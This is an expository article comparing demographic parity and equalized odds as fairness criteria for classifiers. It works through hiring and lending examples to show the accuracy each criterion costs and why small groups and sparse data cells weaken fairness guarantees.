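# Equalized Odds and Demographic Parity: What Each Costs in Accuracy, and Why Small Groups Are Hit Hardest

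## The two criteria and how they divide the data

Demographic parity and equalized odds are two statistical criteria for judging whether a classifier treats groups of people alike. A classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past records, that gives each person a positive or negative decision, such as granting or refusing a loan. Demographic parity requires the share of people who get the positive decision to be the same in every group. Equalized odds requires this separately for each true outcome. Among people who would repay a loan, the share who get one must be the same in every group, and the same applies among people who would not repay. Meeting either criterion usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Which one lowers it more depends on the data, and having few records for a group complicates both the loss and its measurement.

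### Definitions

Let G stand for a person's group, Y for the true outcome (1 if positive, 0 if negative) and Ŷ for the classifier's decision. Demographic parity, which many writers call statistical parity or independence, means that Ŷ is statistically independent of G:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = P(Ŷ = 1), for every group g.

The left-hand side is the selection rate of group g, the share of its members who receive the positive decision from the classifier. The parity gap is the largest difference in selection rate between any two groups.

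Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds as an alternative. It requires independence only among people who share a true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y), for every group g and for both y = 1 and y = 0.

When y = 1, the left-hand side is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of truly positive people who get the positive decision. When y = 0, it is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of truly negative people who get that decision. The odds gap is the largest difference between groups in TPR or the largest difference in FPR, whichever is larger. This is the method given in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source fairness toolkit.

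Equal opportunity, from the same 2016 paper, keeps only the y = 1 half of equalized odds. People who would pay back a loan must have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but approval rates for those who would default can differ between groups.

A group's base rate also matters, although it appears in none of these definitions. It is the share of the group's members whose true outcome is positive.

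### An example and an identity

An employer has 1,000 applicants. Group A has 800, of whom 400 are qualified, so its base rate is 50%. Group B has 200, of whom 40 are qualified, so its base rate is 20%. The employer's classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds.

In group A, the classifier selects 320 of the 400 qualified applicants and 40 of the 400 unqualified ones, for a total of 360 people, or 45% of the group. In group B, it selects 32 of the 40 qualified applicants and 16 of the 160 unqualified ones, for a total of 48 people, or 24% of the group. Qualified applicants have an 80% chance of selection in either group and unqualified applicants have a 10% chance, yet members of group A get interviews at nearly twice the rate of members of group B.

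The reason is simple bookkeeping. Everyone the classifier selects is either qualified or not, so for any group

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

For group A this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and for group B it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. When equalized odds holds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, and subtracting one line from the other leaves

parity gap = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR),

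here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The factor TPR − FPR measures how well the classifier tells qualified people from unqualified ones: it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. So, under equalized odds, a better classifier has a *larger* parity gap. A perfect one would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B, and the gap would be the whole difference in base rates.

Both criteria can therefore hold only if that product is zero, which means that either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, making the classifier no better than chance. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove this in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and illustrate it with an invented mortgage lender. A third of its 6,000 older applicants would repay on time, compared with a tenth of its 2,000 younger ones. Both criteria hold if the lender selects 30% of each group and picks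 repayers and defaulters at the same rate. If the TPR rises to 70% in both groups while the FPR stays at 30%, the classifier becomes useful, but the lender then selects 43% of older applicants and 34% of younger ones.

Starting from parity leads to the same conclusion. If both groups have the same selection rate q, the pairs of FPR and TPR that produce it form a straight line for each group, with slope 1 − 1/(base rate). The slope is −1 for group A and −4 for group B. Group B's line is steeper because it has four unqualified applicants for each qualified one, so a one-point increase in FPR adds as many selections as a four-point increase in TPR. The two lines cross only where FPR and TPR both equal q, which means qualified and unqualified applicants are selected at the same rate, as in a lottery.

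All this concerns exact equality. If base rates differ by two percentage points, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a parity gap of at most two points, and few people would worry about the conflict. The conflict matters when base rates are far apart.

Equal error rates do not guarantee equal accuracy either, although Hardt and colleagues, like Fairlearn, describe equalized odds as enforcing equally high accuracy across groups. In the example, the classifier is right about 680 of 800 people in group A (85%) and 176 of 200 in group B (88%). Its accuracy is higher in group B because this classifier is better at recognising unqualified applicants than qualified ones, and unqualified applicants make up 80% of group B but only 50% of group A.

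### Is equalized odds "stricter"?

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds without satisfying demographic parity, because predictions that are independent of group within each outcome can still depend on group overall. In the example, equalized odds holds, yet the parity gap is 21 points. Fairlearn calls equalized odds stricter than demographic parity because predictions must be "not only independent of sensitive group membership" but also equal in their true and false positive rates across groups. Read literally, this wrongly implies that any classifier satisfying equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity.

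Parity does not imply equalized odds, either. Leave group A's decisions as they are, with 45% selected, and vary only what happens to the 200 people in group B:

| Treatment of group B | Selected | Qualified among them | TPR | FPR | What holds between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as group A | 48 | 32 | 80% | 10% | Equalized odds, and so equal opportunity |
| 42 more unqualified people selected | 90 | 32 | 80% | 36% | Parity and equal opportunity |
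| 90 people picked by lot | 90 | 18 | 45% | 45% | Parity only |

The middle row shows that a useful classifier can satisfy both equal opportunity and parity even when base rates differ, but its false positive rates will then be unequal. Bargh and colleagues give a similar example in which both groups have a selection rate of 30% and a TPR of 70%, while the FPR is 10% in one group and about 26% in the other.

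Equalized odds is still "stricter" in one sense, because it conditions on the true outcome as well as the group. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write parity as one equation per group and equalized odds as two per group, one for each true outcome. If a cell is the set of people who share both a group and a true outcome, two groups make four cells and ten groups make twenty.

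The size of the cells matters more than their number. An employer who checks demographic parity compares 800 people in group A with 200 in group B. Checking equalized odds means comparing 400 qualified people with 40, and 400 unqualified people with 160. If the classifier's decision changes for one qualified applicant in group B, that group's selection rate moves by half a percentage point and its true positive rate by two and a half.

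This is the source of sampling error, the difference between a rate measured on a limited sample and the true rate. Its typical size, for a rate r measured on n people, is √(r(1 − r)/n). In group B, it is about 3.0 percentage points for the selection rate, 6.3 for the true positive rate and 2.4 for the false positive rate. Equalized odds depends on the last two, but only the true positive rate is harder to measure here than the selection rate, because it is measured on the smallest cell, the 40 qualified people. The false positive rate is slightly easier to measure than the selection rate, since rates near zero vary less.

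A toy data set in Fairlearn's documentation shows how much a few people can affect the odds gap. It has 18 records in three groups, and the toolkit reports a parity gap of 0.25 and an odds gap of 1.0, the largest possible. Working through the records by hand shows that three people produce the maximum gap. One group has two truly negative people, who both get the positive decision, and another group has only one, who does not. Reversing the decision for that one person lowers the odds gap to 0.33 and leaves the parity gap at 0.25.

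The documentation does warn that an imbalance between positive and negative outcomes makes the statistical problems of small groups worse. Much of the theoretical work doesn't address these problems. Hardt and colleagues assume that groups and outcomes are "reasonably well balanced", so that samples give very accurate estimates, and then treat the true rates as known. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, likewise deals with whole populations rather than samples. This is a sensible way to clarify the concepts, but we can learn little from it about a group with 40 qualified members.

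### The case against parity, and a reply

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds to fix two flaws in demographic parity, and they credit a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues with pointing out both.

One flaw of parity is that it permits careless selection. In the last row of the table, the employer chooses carefully in group A, where 320 of the 360 people selected are qualified, and selects at random in group B, where 18 of 90 are. Parity still holds because the selection rates match. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen unintentionally when there is little training data for one group, because the classifier has not learned whom to pick there. The textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan adds that the people hired carelessly will do worse on average, which will give their group an undeserved bad track record.

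Equalized odds rules out the lottery in group B, because the true and false positive rates would no longer match across the groups. But the people selected from group B can still have a worse track record. Under equalized odds in the example, 89% of the people selected from group A are qualified (320 of 360), compared with 67% of those from group B (32 of 48), purely because group B has a lower base rate. Fairlearn states that equalized odds does not create the selection problem. That seems right about careless selection, but an employer who looked back only at the people it had hired would still see a difference between the groups.

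The other flaw is that parity forbids a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. This bears directly on cost. Call the accuracy that a criterion takes from the best possible classifier, with the data distribution fully known, its population cost. Suppose the employer could tell perfectly who is qualified. Equalized odds would then cost nothing, as TPR would be 100% and FPR 0% in both groups. Parity would force mistakes. The way to make the fewest is to leave group A alone, with 400 of 800 selected, and to select 100 people in group B, of whom at least 60 must be unqualified. Overall accuracy falls by 6 percentage points, which sounds modest, but every one of the errors lands in the smaller group, where 30% of the decisions are now wrong. Matching group A to group B's 20% instead would mean turning away 240 qualified people. Accuracy alone favours putting the errors where there are fewer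 people to be wrong about. (Whether 60 unexpected interviews harm group B is another question, and with loans that people cannot repay the answer may well differ.)

Hardt and colleagues remark that a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, since its predictions match what actually happens. That argument depends on a trustworthy Y, whereas parity has the advantage that it can be checked without knowing the true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues, of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, note that official practice often relies on parity for this reason. They show that it is equivalent to a test used in the Netherlands, which compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. In the example, group B supplies 20% of the applicants and, under equalized odds, receives 12% of the interviews (48 of 408). An outsider could establish this without judging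 anyone's qualifications, but could not calculate the true positive rate, which is also misleading if the recorded outcomes are biased.

Demographic parity counts only selections, so it cannot distinguish the second and third rows of the table, though the employer finds 32 qualified people in one and 18 in the other. A classifier can also fail parity even when its error rates are equal across groups. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend examining base rates before relying on parity, which is good advice but hard to follow when outcomes are missing. According to Fairlearn, the choice between the criteria depends on what one believes about the data. Parity suits data that misrepresent the world or that accurately record an unjust one. Equalized odds assumes that the recorded outcome is a good measure of what matters.

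US employment regulators have long used a looser form of parity called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as initial evidence of discrimination. However, the National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its part of the guidelines behind the rule.

### Where to enforce a criterion

A developer can intervene in the data, the training objective or the finished model's decisions. Changing the data means altering or reweighting the records before training. Agarwal and colleagues found that existing methods of this kind, which usually try to produce one transformed data set for every learning algorithm, left substantial unfairness in the resulting classifiers. Their own method works during training. It repeatedly retrains an ordinary learning algorithm with different penalties on the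 examples, looking for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy the criterion. It does not need the group label after training.

Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes its decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues show how to do this with the least loss, and the example's numbers could have come about this way. Suppose the original classifier had a true positive rate of 90% in group A and 80% in group B, with a false positive rate of 10% in both. In group A it selected 400 people, 360 of them qualified. Changing yes-or-no decisions can't make the classifier better at telling who is qualified in group B, so group A's true positive rate has to fall. The employer randomly turns away 45 of the 400 people selected in group A and randomly accepts 5 of the 400 rejected. On average, that leaves 320 qualified and 40 unqualified people selected, which matches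 group B's rates of 80% and 10%.

Accuracy in group A has fallen from 90% to 85%, and nobody in group B is better off. This is levelling down, which achieves equality by making decisions worse for the better-served group without helping the other. If the model produces a score instead of a yes or no, the developer has more options because each group can have its own threshold. Agarwal and colleagues object that, in both cases, the decision-maker must know each person's group when deciding, and the result may not be the most accurate classifier that meets the criterion.

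Levelling down also shows why the perfect predictor is a poor guide to which criterion reduces accuracy more. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 50%, and the best available classifier reaches a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% in one group, but only 80% and 20% in the other. It selects half of each group, so it already satisfies demographic parity with no loss of accuracy. Equalized odds would require lowering accuracy in the better-served group from 90% to 80%.

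## Credit scores: the cost of each criterion when data are plentiful

Hardt and colleagues also worked out what the criteria would cost a lender, using a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003. The scores run from 300 to 850 and came from the credit bureau TransUnion, though they are called FICO scores in the paper, after the best-known American brand. The data divide people into four racial groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. A defaulter is anyone who went at least 90 days without paying a debt on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

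### A lender with five policies

That definition of default is broad. Lenders commonly ask for a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan. That cutoff corresponds to an 18% rate of default on some account, but only about a 2% chance of default on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broad definition because more defaults make the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity easier to see. The results are therefore more useful as an illustration than as an estimate of what a real lender would lose.

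Their imaginary lender makes money when at least 82% of borrowers repay. Lending to one defaulter costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away one person who would have repaid. They calculated the lender's best cutoffs under five policies:

| Policy | How the lender sets its cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, at the score where 82% of that group repay | 100% |
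| Race-blind | One for everybody, at the score where 82% repay overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, so that the same share of repayers qualifies | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group with a lottery between them, so that the same shares of repayers and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group, so that the same share of all members qualifies | 69.8% |

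Parity costs this lender 30% of its maximum profit, equalized odds 20% and equal opportunity 7%. Ignoring race costs the lender almost nothing, but black people who would repay then have a much harder time getting a loan than white or Asian people who would repay. Parity reverses that difference. Equalized odds removes it but also makes the lender more cautious, so people of every race who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan. The profit figures don't include this harm to borrowers.

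These percentages also don't measure accuracy, which can fall as profit rises. Suppose this lender uses the employer's classifier on the same two groups of 800 and 200 people, with repayers in place of qualified applicants, and that it earns 18 on each repaid loan and loses 82 on each default. In group A, 320 borrowers repay and 40 default, for a profit of 2,480. In group B, 32 repay and 16 default, for a loss of 736, even though the lender is right about 88% of the group. Refusing everyone in group B would raise the lender's total profit from 1,744 to 2,480 but lower its overall accuracy from 85.6% to 84%.

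### From ROC curves to cutoffs

The policies are easiest to compare on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. When a group's cutoff is so high that nobody qualifies, both rates are zero, which is the bottom left corner. As the cutoff falls, both rates rise until everybody qualifies at the top right. The path between these corners is the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A useless score gives a diagonal line, because repayers and defaulters qualify at the same rate. The better the score separates them, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where all repayers and no defaulters qualify.

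A low curve means that the score separates a group's repayers from its defaulters less accurately, not that the group defaults more. In the credit data, the scores were less accurate for the minority groups than for white people.

The lender can also reach any point on the straight line between two points on the curve by choosing at random between their cutoffs for each applicant. A group's reachable region is therefore everything between the diagonal and its curve, with straight lines bridging any dents in the curve.

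Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group, and demographic parity requires the same selection rate. A lender can meet either criterion with one fixed cutoff per group. Equalized odds requires both the true and false positive rates to match, so every group must be at the same point on the ROC plot. The groups' curves may meet only at the corners, where the lender accepts everyone or no one, so the lender has to look for a point that every group can reach. The best such points lie on whichever curve is lowest at each false positive rate. The group with that curve can use an ordinary cutoff, but every other group must be moved below its own curve, which requires the lender to randomize some decisions.

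Suppose that at an FPR of 10%, the score can reach a TPR of 85% in one group but only 80% in another. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender aims for a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both. In the first group, a strict cutoff might give a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 4%, and a lenient one 90% and 16%. If the lender accepts everyone above the strict cutoff and a random half of the people between the two, it gets exactly 80% and 10%. But it has to ignore the fact that people just below the strict cutoff are safer than people just above the lenient one. Equalized odds therefore forces the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify.

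Equal opportunity lets the lender keep using its better information about white applicants, but minority defaulters then get loans more easily than white defaulters do. Hardt and colleagues think the incentives are still right, because the lender pays for its own poor predictions and can respond by collecting better data. Equalized odds strengthens this incentive, since the lender's loss from predicting badly for a small group is not proportional to the group's size.

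### Two cases that reverse the ranking

The credit study might suggest that parity is always the expensive criterion. The employer's two groups show that it depends on the data.

With perfect prediction, as before, equalized odds doesn't lower accuracy and parity lowers it by 6 points, all from errors in group B. The 6 points are the difference in base rates (0.3) multiplied by the smaller group's share of applicants (0.2). Better technology can't remove this loss. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that when base rates differ, no algorithm that satisfies parity can have a small error in both groups. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by no more than its error rate, so if the selection rates are equal, the two error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. Here they add up to at least 30 points, however the employer divides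 the errors between the groups and however small group B is.

Suppose instead that the best classifier for group A has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, and that the employer's data don't help predict who is qualified in group B. Without any criterion, the employer uses the classifier in group A and rejects everyone in group B, since only 20% are qualified. It correctly classifies 680 people in group A and 160 in group B, or 84% overall.

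Group B's region has shrunk to the diagonal, so under equalized odds the employer must now choose applicants from group A by lottery too. The most accurate lottery interviews nobody in either group. That decision is correct only for the 560 unqualified applicants, so accuracy falls by 28 points.

Demographic parity lowers accuracy much less. The employer can keep selecting 45% of group A and choose 90 people from group B by lot. On average, 18 of them are qualified and 72 are not, a net loss of 54 correct decisions, or 5.4 points. The loss is even smaller if the employer uses a score to select from group A, because it can raise that group's cutoff a little and then select fewer people from group B. The higher cutoff excludes only people whose chance of being qualified is close to 50%, so it has little effect on accuracy in group A.

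| Situation | Criterion | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | None, or equalized odds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect prediction | Parity | 100% | 70% | 94% |
| Data useless for B | None | 85% | 80% | 84% |
| Data useless for B | Equalized odds | 50% | 80% | 56% |
| Data useless for B | Parity | 85% | 53% | 78.6% |

Demographic parity makes decisions in group B worse in both situations, whereas equalized odds leaves group B's accuracy at 80% and lowers only group A's. Equalized odds is therefore a pure case of levelling down here.

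This example also illustrates Hardt and colleagues' point about group size. If group B shrinks to 20 people, four of them qualified, parity lowers accuracy by about 0.7 points, because fewer people are selected by lot. Equalized odds lowers it by 34 points, more than before, because the 800 people in group A are now a larger share of the total. This loss is a strong reason to find better data about those 20 people, but if no better data exist, the rule greatly reduces accuracy.

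As a rough rule, then, demographic parity substantially reduces accuracy when base rates differ between groups, and equalized odds does so when one group's outcomes are harder to predict than another's. Equalized odds still loses a little accuracy when two groups have the same ROC curve but different base rates, because the most accurate cutoff is at a different point on the curve for each group and equalized odds requires the same point for both. In the credit data, the groups differed in both base rates and predictability, and the base rates mattered more for that lender.

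Equalized odds can greatly reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal, if outcomes are easier to predict in one group than in the other. In *Beyond Blackwell*, van Rooyen (2026) constructs a case with two equally large groups, each with a base rate of 50%. A signal reports the true outcome perfectly in one group and with some errors in the other. If the error rate in the second group is 10%, a classifier that follows the signal is wrong 5% of the time overall. It satisfies demographic parity with no loss of accuracy, since it selects half of each group. Under equalized odds, the error rises to 50%, the same as with no signal.

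This happens because the decision rule in this example can't use group membership. It must respond to the signal in the same way for everyone, and the only such rules with equal odds are those that ignore the signal. A rule that could use group membership could instead reverse a random 10% of decisions in the well-predicted group, which would make both groups equally noisy and leave an overall error of 10%. Equalized odds therefore raises the error in this example by 5 percentage points if the decision-maker may use group membership and by 45 if it may not. The result also depends on requiring exactly equal odds. The original classifier has an odds gap of 10 points, so a regulator who tolerated a gap of that size would not require any change.

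### The best classifier under each criterion

Theorists can now describe the best classifier both with and without a criterion, which is what a population cost compares. Write p for the probability that a person's true outcome is positive, given everything the decision-maker knows about them. With no criterion, the most accurate rule is to accept everyone with p above 1/2. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, show that under parity the best rule still uses a cutoff on p, but moves it in opposite directions in the two groups:

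cutoff = 1/2 ± t / (2 × the group's share of the population).

The number t is the same for both groups, and the best rule uses the smallest t that brings the parity gap within the limit. Group B has a quarter as many people as group A, so its cutoff moves four times as far. If t is 0.08, group A's cutoff rises from 50% to 55% and group B's falls from 50% to 30%.

These numbers come from comparing how many correct decisions each change loses per percentage point of parity gap closed. Accepting someone in group B with a 30% chance of being qualified replaces a rejection that was 70% likely to be right, so it loses 0.4 correct decisions on average. It raises group B's selection rate by 1/200. Rejecting someone in group A with a 55% chance loses only 0.1 correct decisions, but it lowers group A's selection rate by just 1/800. Both changes therefore lose 0.8 correct decisions per point. An employer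 who wants to reach parity with the smallest loss of accuracy will make decisions in the smaller group that are less likely to be right, even with unlimited data.

For equal opportunity, the formula uses the share of all applicants who are qualified members of each group, instead of the group's size. These shares are 0.4 for group A and 0.04 for group B, so the cutoffs become 1/(2 − t/0.4) and 1/(2 + t/0.04), respectively. Group B has a tenth as many qualified members as group A, so the imbalance is larger than under parity.

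Zeng and colleagues also prove that, for criteria like these two, each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The first decisions to change are those where either outcome is about equally likely, so changing them barely lowers accuracy. A decision-maker who stops a little short of exact equality may therefore avoid a good part of the loss.

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, describe the same solution person by person. They start from the most accurate unconstrained classifier and choose which of its decisions to reverse. Each person gets a "bias score", which is the amount by which reversing their decision would narrow the gap, divided by the accuracy lost by reversing it. For parity or equal opportunity, the most accurate classifier that meets the criterion reverses every decision whose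 score passes a single threshold. The calculation can use an estimate of each person's probable group, so the decision-maker need not know the group.

Equalized odds needs two bias scores per person, one for each true outcome, and the rule reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two exceeds 1. Because the rule combines two scores, tightening the permitted odds gap can restore a decision that a looser limit reversed. Chen and colleagues saw this happen to some decisions in a simulation with 1,200 people when they tightened the gap from 0.15 to 0.01. Individual decisions therefore cannot be ranked in a single order of unfairness under equalized odds.

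Their rule for equalized odds uses no lottery, which seems to contradict Hardt and colleagues. The difference comes from their assumption that the two bias scores vary together continuously. The assumption fails if the decision-maker knows everyone's group, because each group's scores then lie on one straight line. The best rule's boundary can run exactly along that line, which leaves the whole group tied, and a lottery has to break the tie. Zeng and colleagues' formula for equalized odds uses one fixed cutoff per group for any permitted gap above zero, which looks too general. Fixed cutoffs keep each group on its own ROC curve. When the curves are far apart and the permitted gap is small, the only fixed cutoffs that comply accept almost everyone or almost no one, and a lottery can do better.

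Criteria that compare just one average per group don't require lotteries. Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that the best trade-offs for these criteria always come from a fixed cutoff on p in each group, whether developers change the data, the training or the finished decisions. Their theorem covers parity and equal opportunity, but not equalized odds, which compares two rates at once. It also covers measures of how much a decision helps or harms the people concerned. Under some of these measures, though never under parity, the best rule may accept the people in a group who are *least* likely to succeed and reject the rest.

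Equalized odds divides the data more finely than demographic parity, and the difference grows with the number of possible outcomes. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) treats both criteria as lists of constraints on a post-processing step. Parity needs 2 × groups × outcomes constraints, and equalized odds needs 2 × groups × outcomes². With two groups and ten outcomes, that is 40 constraints for parity and 400 for equalized odds. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the formula for the best classifier to problems with more than two outcomes, but finds that this classifier is difficult to learn from a limited sample.

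### Estimating the best attainable accuracy

A developer whose fair classifier performs badly would like to know whether the criterion or the classifier is to blame. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, provide a ceiling that no classifier can exceed. For each group, take the largest difference between TPR and FPR that any rule can achieve, which is 1 if prediction is perfect and 0 if the data are useless. Under exact equalized odds,

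accuracy ≤ share of the commoner outcome + share of the rarer outcome × the smallest of these differences.

In the employer's case, 56% of applicants are unqualified and 44% are qualified. If the data are useless for group B, the ceiling is 0.56 + 0.44 × 0, or 56%, which is the accuracy the employer got by rejecting everyone. If prediction is perfect, it is 100%. Between these extremes, the ceiling can be higher than the accuracy a classifier can reach. For example, if a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% are the best possible in both groups, the ceiling is 86.8%, but the classifier with those rates is right 85.6% of the time.

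The formula contains the smallest difference because equalized odds limits every group to the level of the worst-predicted one. On three standard data sets, Zhong and Tandon estimate that exact equalized odds lowers the ceiling on accuracy from 91% to 89% for census incomes, from 81% to 72% for law school records and from 80% to 70% for recidivism. The drop in the ceiling is only a rough guide to the accuracy lost, since the best real classifier may be well below the ceiling both with and without equalized odds.

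Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the best possible trade-off using only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome. Their algorithm applies the shifted cutoffs to these probabilities and searches for the value of t that gives the desired gap. They tested it on simulated data, images that many people had labelled, and census incomes. The estimated minimum error was below the error of every trained classifier they compared it with, as it should be. Under parity, another estimator, MIFPO, gave an even lower error, which they attribute to its optimizing a different quantity. The method handles parity and equal opportunity but not full equalized odds. It also needs many more records to locate the cutoff accurately when a group is a small share of the population.

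The population results do not account for limited data. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) point out in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that finding the exact trade-off requires full knowledge of the data distribution, and that a designer with a limited sample can only approximate it. Hardt and colleagues prove that the extra loss from using an imperfect score is at most 2√2, or about 2.8, times its largest error, where the error is the difference between the shares of a cell that pass a given cutoff under the imperfect score and under the ideal one. The worst cell determines this bound, so a score that is poor for one cell has a weak guarantee even if it is excellent for the other three.

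They do not ask how large that error would be for a cell with few people. Here too they treat the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome as known and "ignore the effect of finite sample perturbations".

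## A learning algorithm whose guarantee depends on cell size

A developer with limited data can only estimate the rates that parity and equalized odds compare, so a classifier may satisfy a criterion on its training records and violate it on new people. Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on that violation for their training method, whose code they released as Fairlearn. The limit depends on how many people the data include in each group under parity, or in each cell under equalized odds.

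### Training as a game

Agarwal and colleagues set up their repeated retraining as a game between two parts of the program. The learner proposes a classifier, and the penalizer sets a penalty for each constraint. The learner then pays

error rate + the sum, over all constraints, of penalty × (violation − tolerance).

Under demographic parity, a violation is the difference between a group's selection rate and the selection rate of the whole population. Under equalized odds, it is the difference between the rate of positive decisions in a cell and the rate among everyone with the same true outcome. The tolerance is the largest violation the developer will allow.

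The penalizer starts with equal penalties. After the learner proposes a classifier, the penalizer raises the penalties on the constraints that classifier broke, and the learner trains a new one against the updated penalties. If the last classifier accepted too few people from a group, the next one is rewarded for accepting more. The sum of the penalties cannot exceed a fixed limit. The game ends when neither side could improve its result by more than a preset amount. For each decision, the finished classifier uses one of all the proposed classifiers, drawn at random.

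The learner's task in each round is ordinary classification in which some mistakes cost more than others, so any standard algorithm that accepts weighted records can do it. Parity changes the cost of giving a person in group a the positive decision by

(penalty on group a) / p_a,

where p_a is the group's share of the training records. Equalized odds uses the penalty on the person's cell and divides by the cell's share, p_(a,y). (Both formulas also contain a smaller correction for the overall rate.) The division is there because each person in a small group or cell makes up more of its rate.

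Suppose a group makes up 500 of 10,000 records, and 50 of its members have a positive outcome. Then 1/p is 20 for the group and 200 for the cell of positive members. Under demographic parity, if the classifier selects too few of the group's members and the penalty is 0.01, each acceptance in the group carries a credit of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 errors. In training, each positive member then counts as much as 1.2 ordinary records and each negative member as much as 0.8. Under equalized odds, if the same penalty applies to a low true positive rate, each acceptance among the 50 positive members carries a credit of 0.01 × 200 = 2 errors, so each of them counts as much as three ordinary records. The total credit available is 100 errors in both cases, but it is spread over 500 people under demographic parity and only 50 under equalized odds.

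The finer division adds little computing time. With two groups, the proven limit on the number of rounds is about a third higher for equalized odds than for parity. The added time is greater for a simpler version of the method, which tries a grid of penalties. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for parity and six for equalized odds, and Agarwal and colleagues consider both too computationally demanding to be practical.

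### What the guarantee promises

Let n_a be the number of training records from group a, and n_(a,y) the number from group a with true outcome y. With high probability, the finished classifier's violations on new people are at most the following, plus any violation the developer chose to allow:

- parity, for each group: of order n_a^(−α)
- equalized odds, for each cell: of order n_(a,y)^(−α)

The exponent α sets how quickly the error shrinks as data accumulate. It is 1/2 for most families of classifiers, including the usual linear models and neural networks, so halving the violation takes four times as many people. "Of order" leaves out logarithmic factors and a constant, which is larger for families flexible enough to fit random labels.

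The number of records in a cell matters because the penalizer uses only averages over the training records. An average over 50 people is typically off by about 7 percentage points if the true rate is near one half, and the other 9,950 records don't reduce this error. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the example. Its last two rows add a second attribute, such as being over 60, that a fifth of the group shares.

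| Whose rate | People | 95% margin, in points | 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group | 500 | 4.4 | 20 |
| Its negative members | 450 | 4.6 | 22 |
| Its positive members | 50 | 13.9 | 200 |
| Members with the second attribute | 100 | 9.8 | 100 |
| Positive members with the second attribute | 10 | 31 | 1,000 |

As with the employer's applicants, the true positive rate is the only rate that is much harder to measure than the selection rate. With the second attribute, even parity has a margin of almost 10 points, and the true positive rate is almost impossible to estimate. Collecting ten times as many records would increase the cell of 50 to 500 and reduce its margin to 4.4 points, but its weight would still be 200 because the weight depends on the cell's share of the records.

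These margins apply to a classifier chosen without looking at the records. A classifier trained on those records can do worse, because it can learn peculiarities of the 50 people that make its true positive rate look right.

### How small cells can lower accuracy

The guarantee also covers the classifier's overall error, in the same way for both criteria. The error exceeds that of the best classifier meeting the criterion by an amount of order n^(−α), where n is the total number of records, regardless of the cell count.

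Dividing the data into smaller cells first weakens the guarantee of fairness and leaves the guarantee of accuracy intact. The theorem assumes that the developer sets the tolerance at least as large as the likely sampling error, so a small cell gets a wide tolerance. The best fair classifier then almost always passes the fairness check on the training records, even if chance makes it look unfair, and the learner can be about as accurate. But the wide tolerance also lets classifiers pass that really are unfair.

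In practice, developers choose much smaller tolerances than the theorem requires. Its formula gives a minimum of 15 points for the group of 500 and 40 for the cell of 50, which would hardly constrain the classifier. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used tolerances between 0.1 and 10 points, the same for every constraint. When the tolerance is smaller than the sampling error, an unlucky sample may make the program reject the best fair classifier, so the accuracy guarantee no longer holds.

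*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017), which studies equalized odds with limited data, gives an extreme case. If one cell has two people and the matching cell in the other group has three, the possible acceptance rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second. Without a lottery, a classifier has equal rates on this sample only if it accepts everyone in both cells or no one in either.

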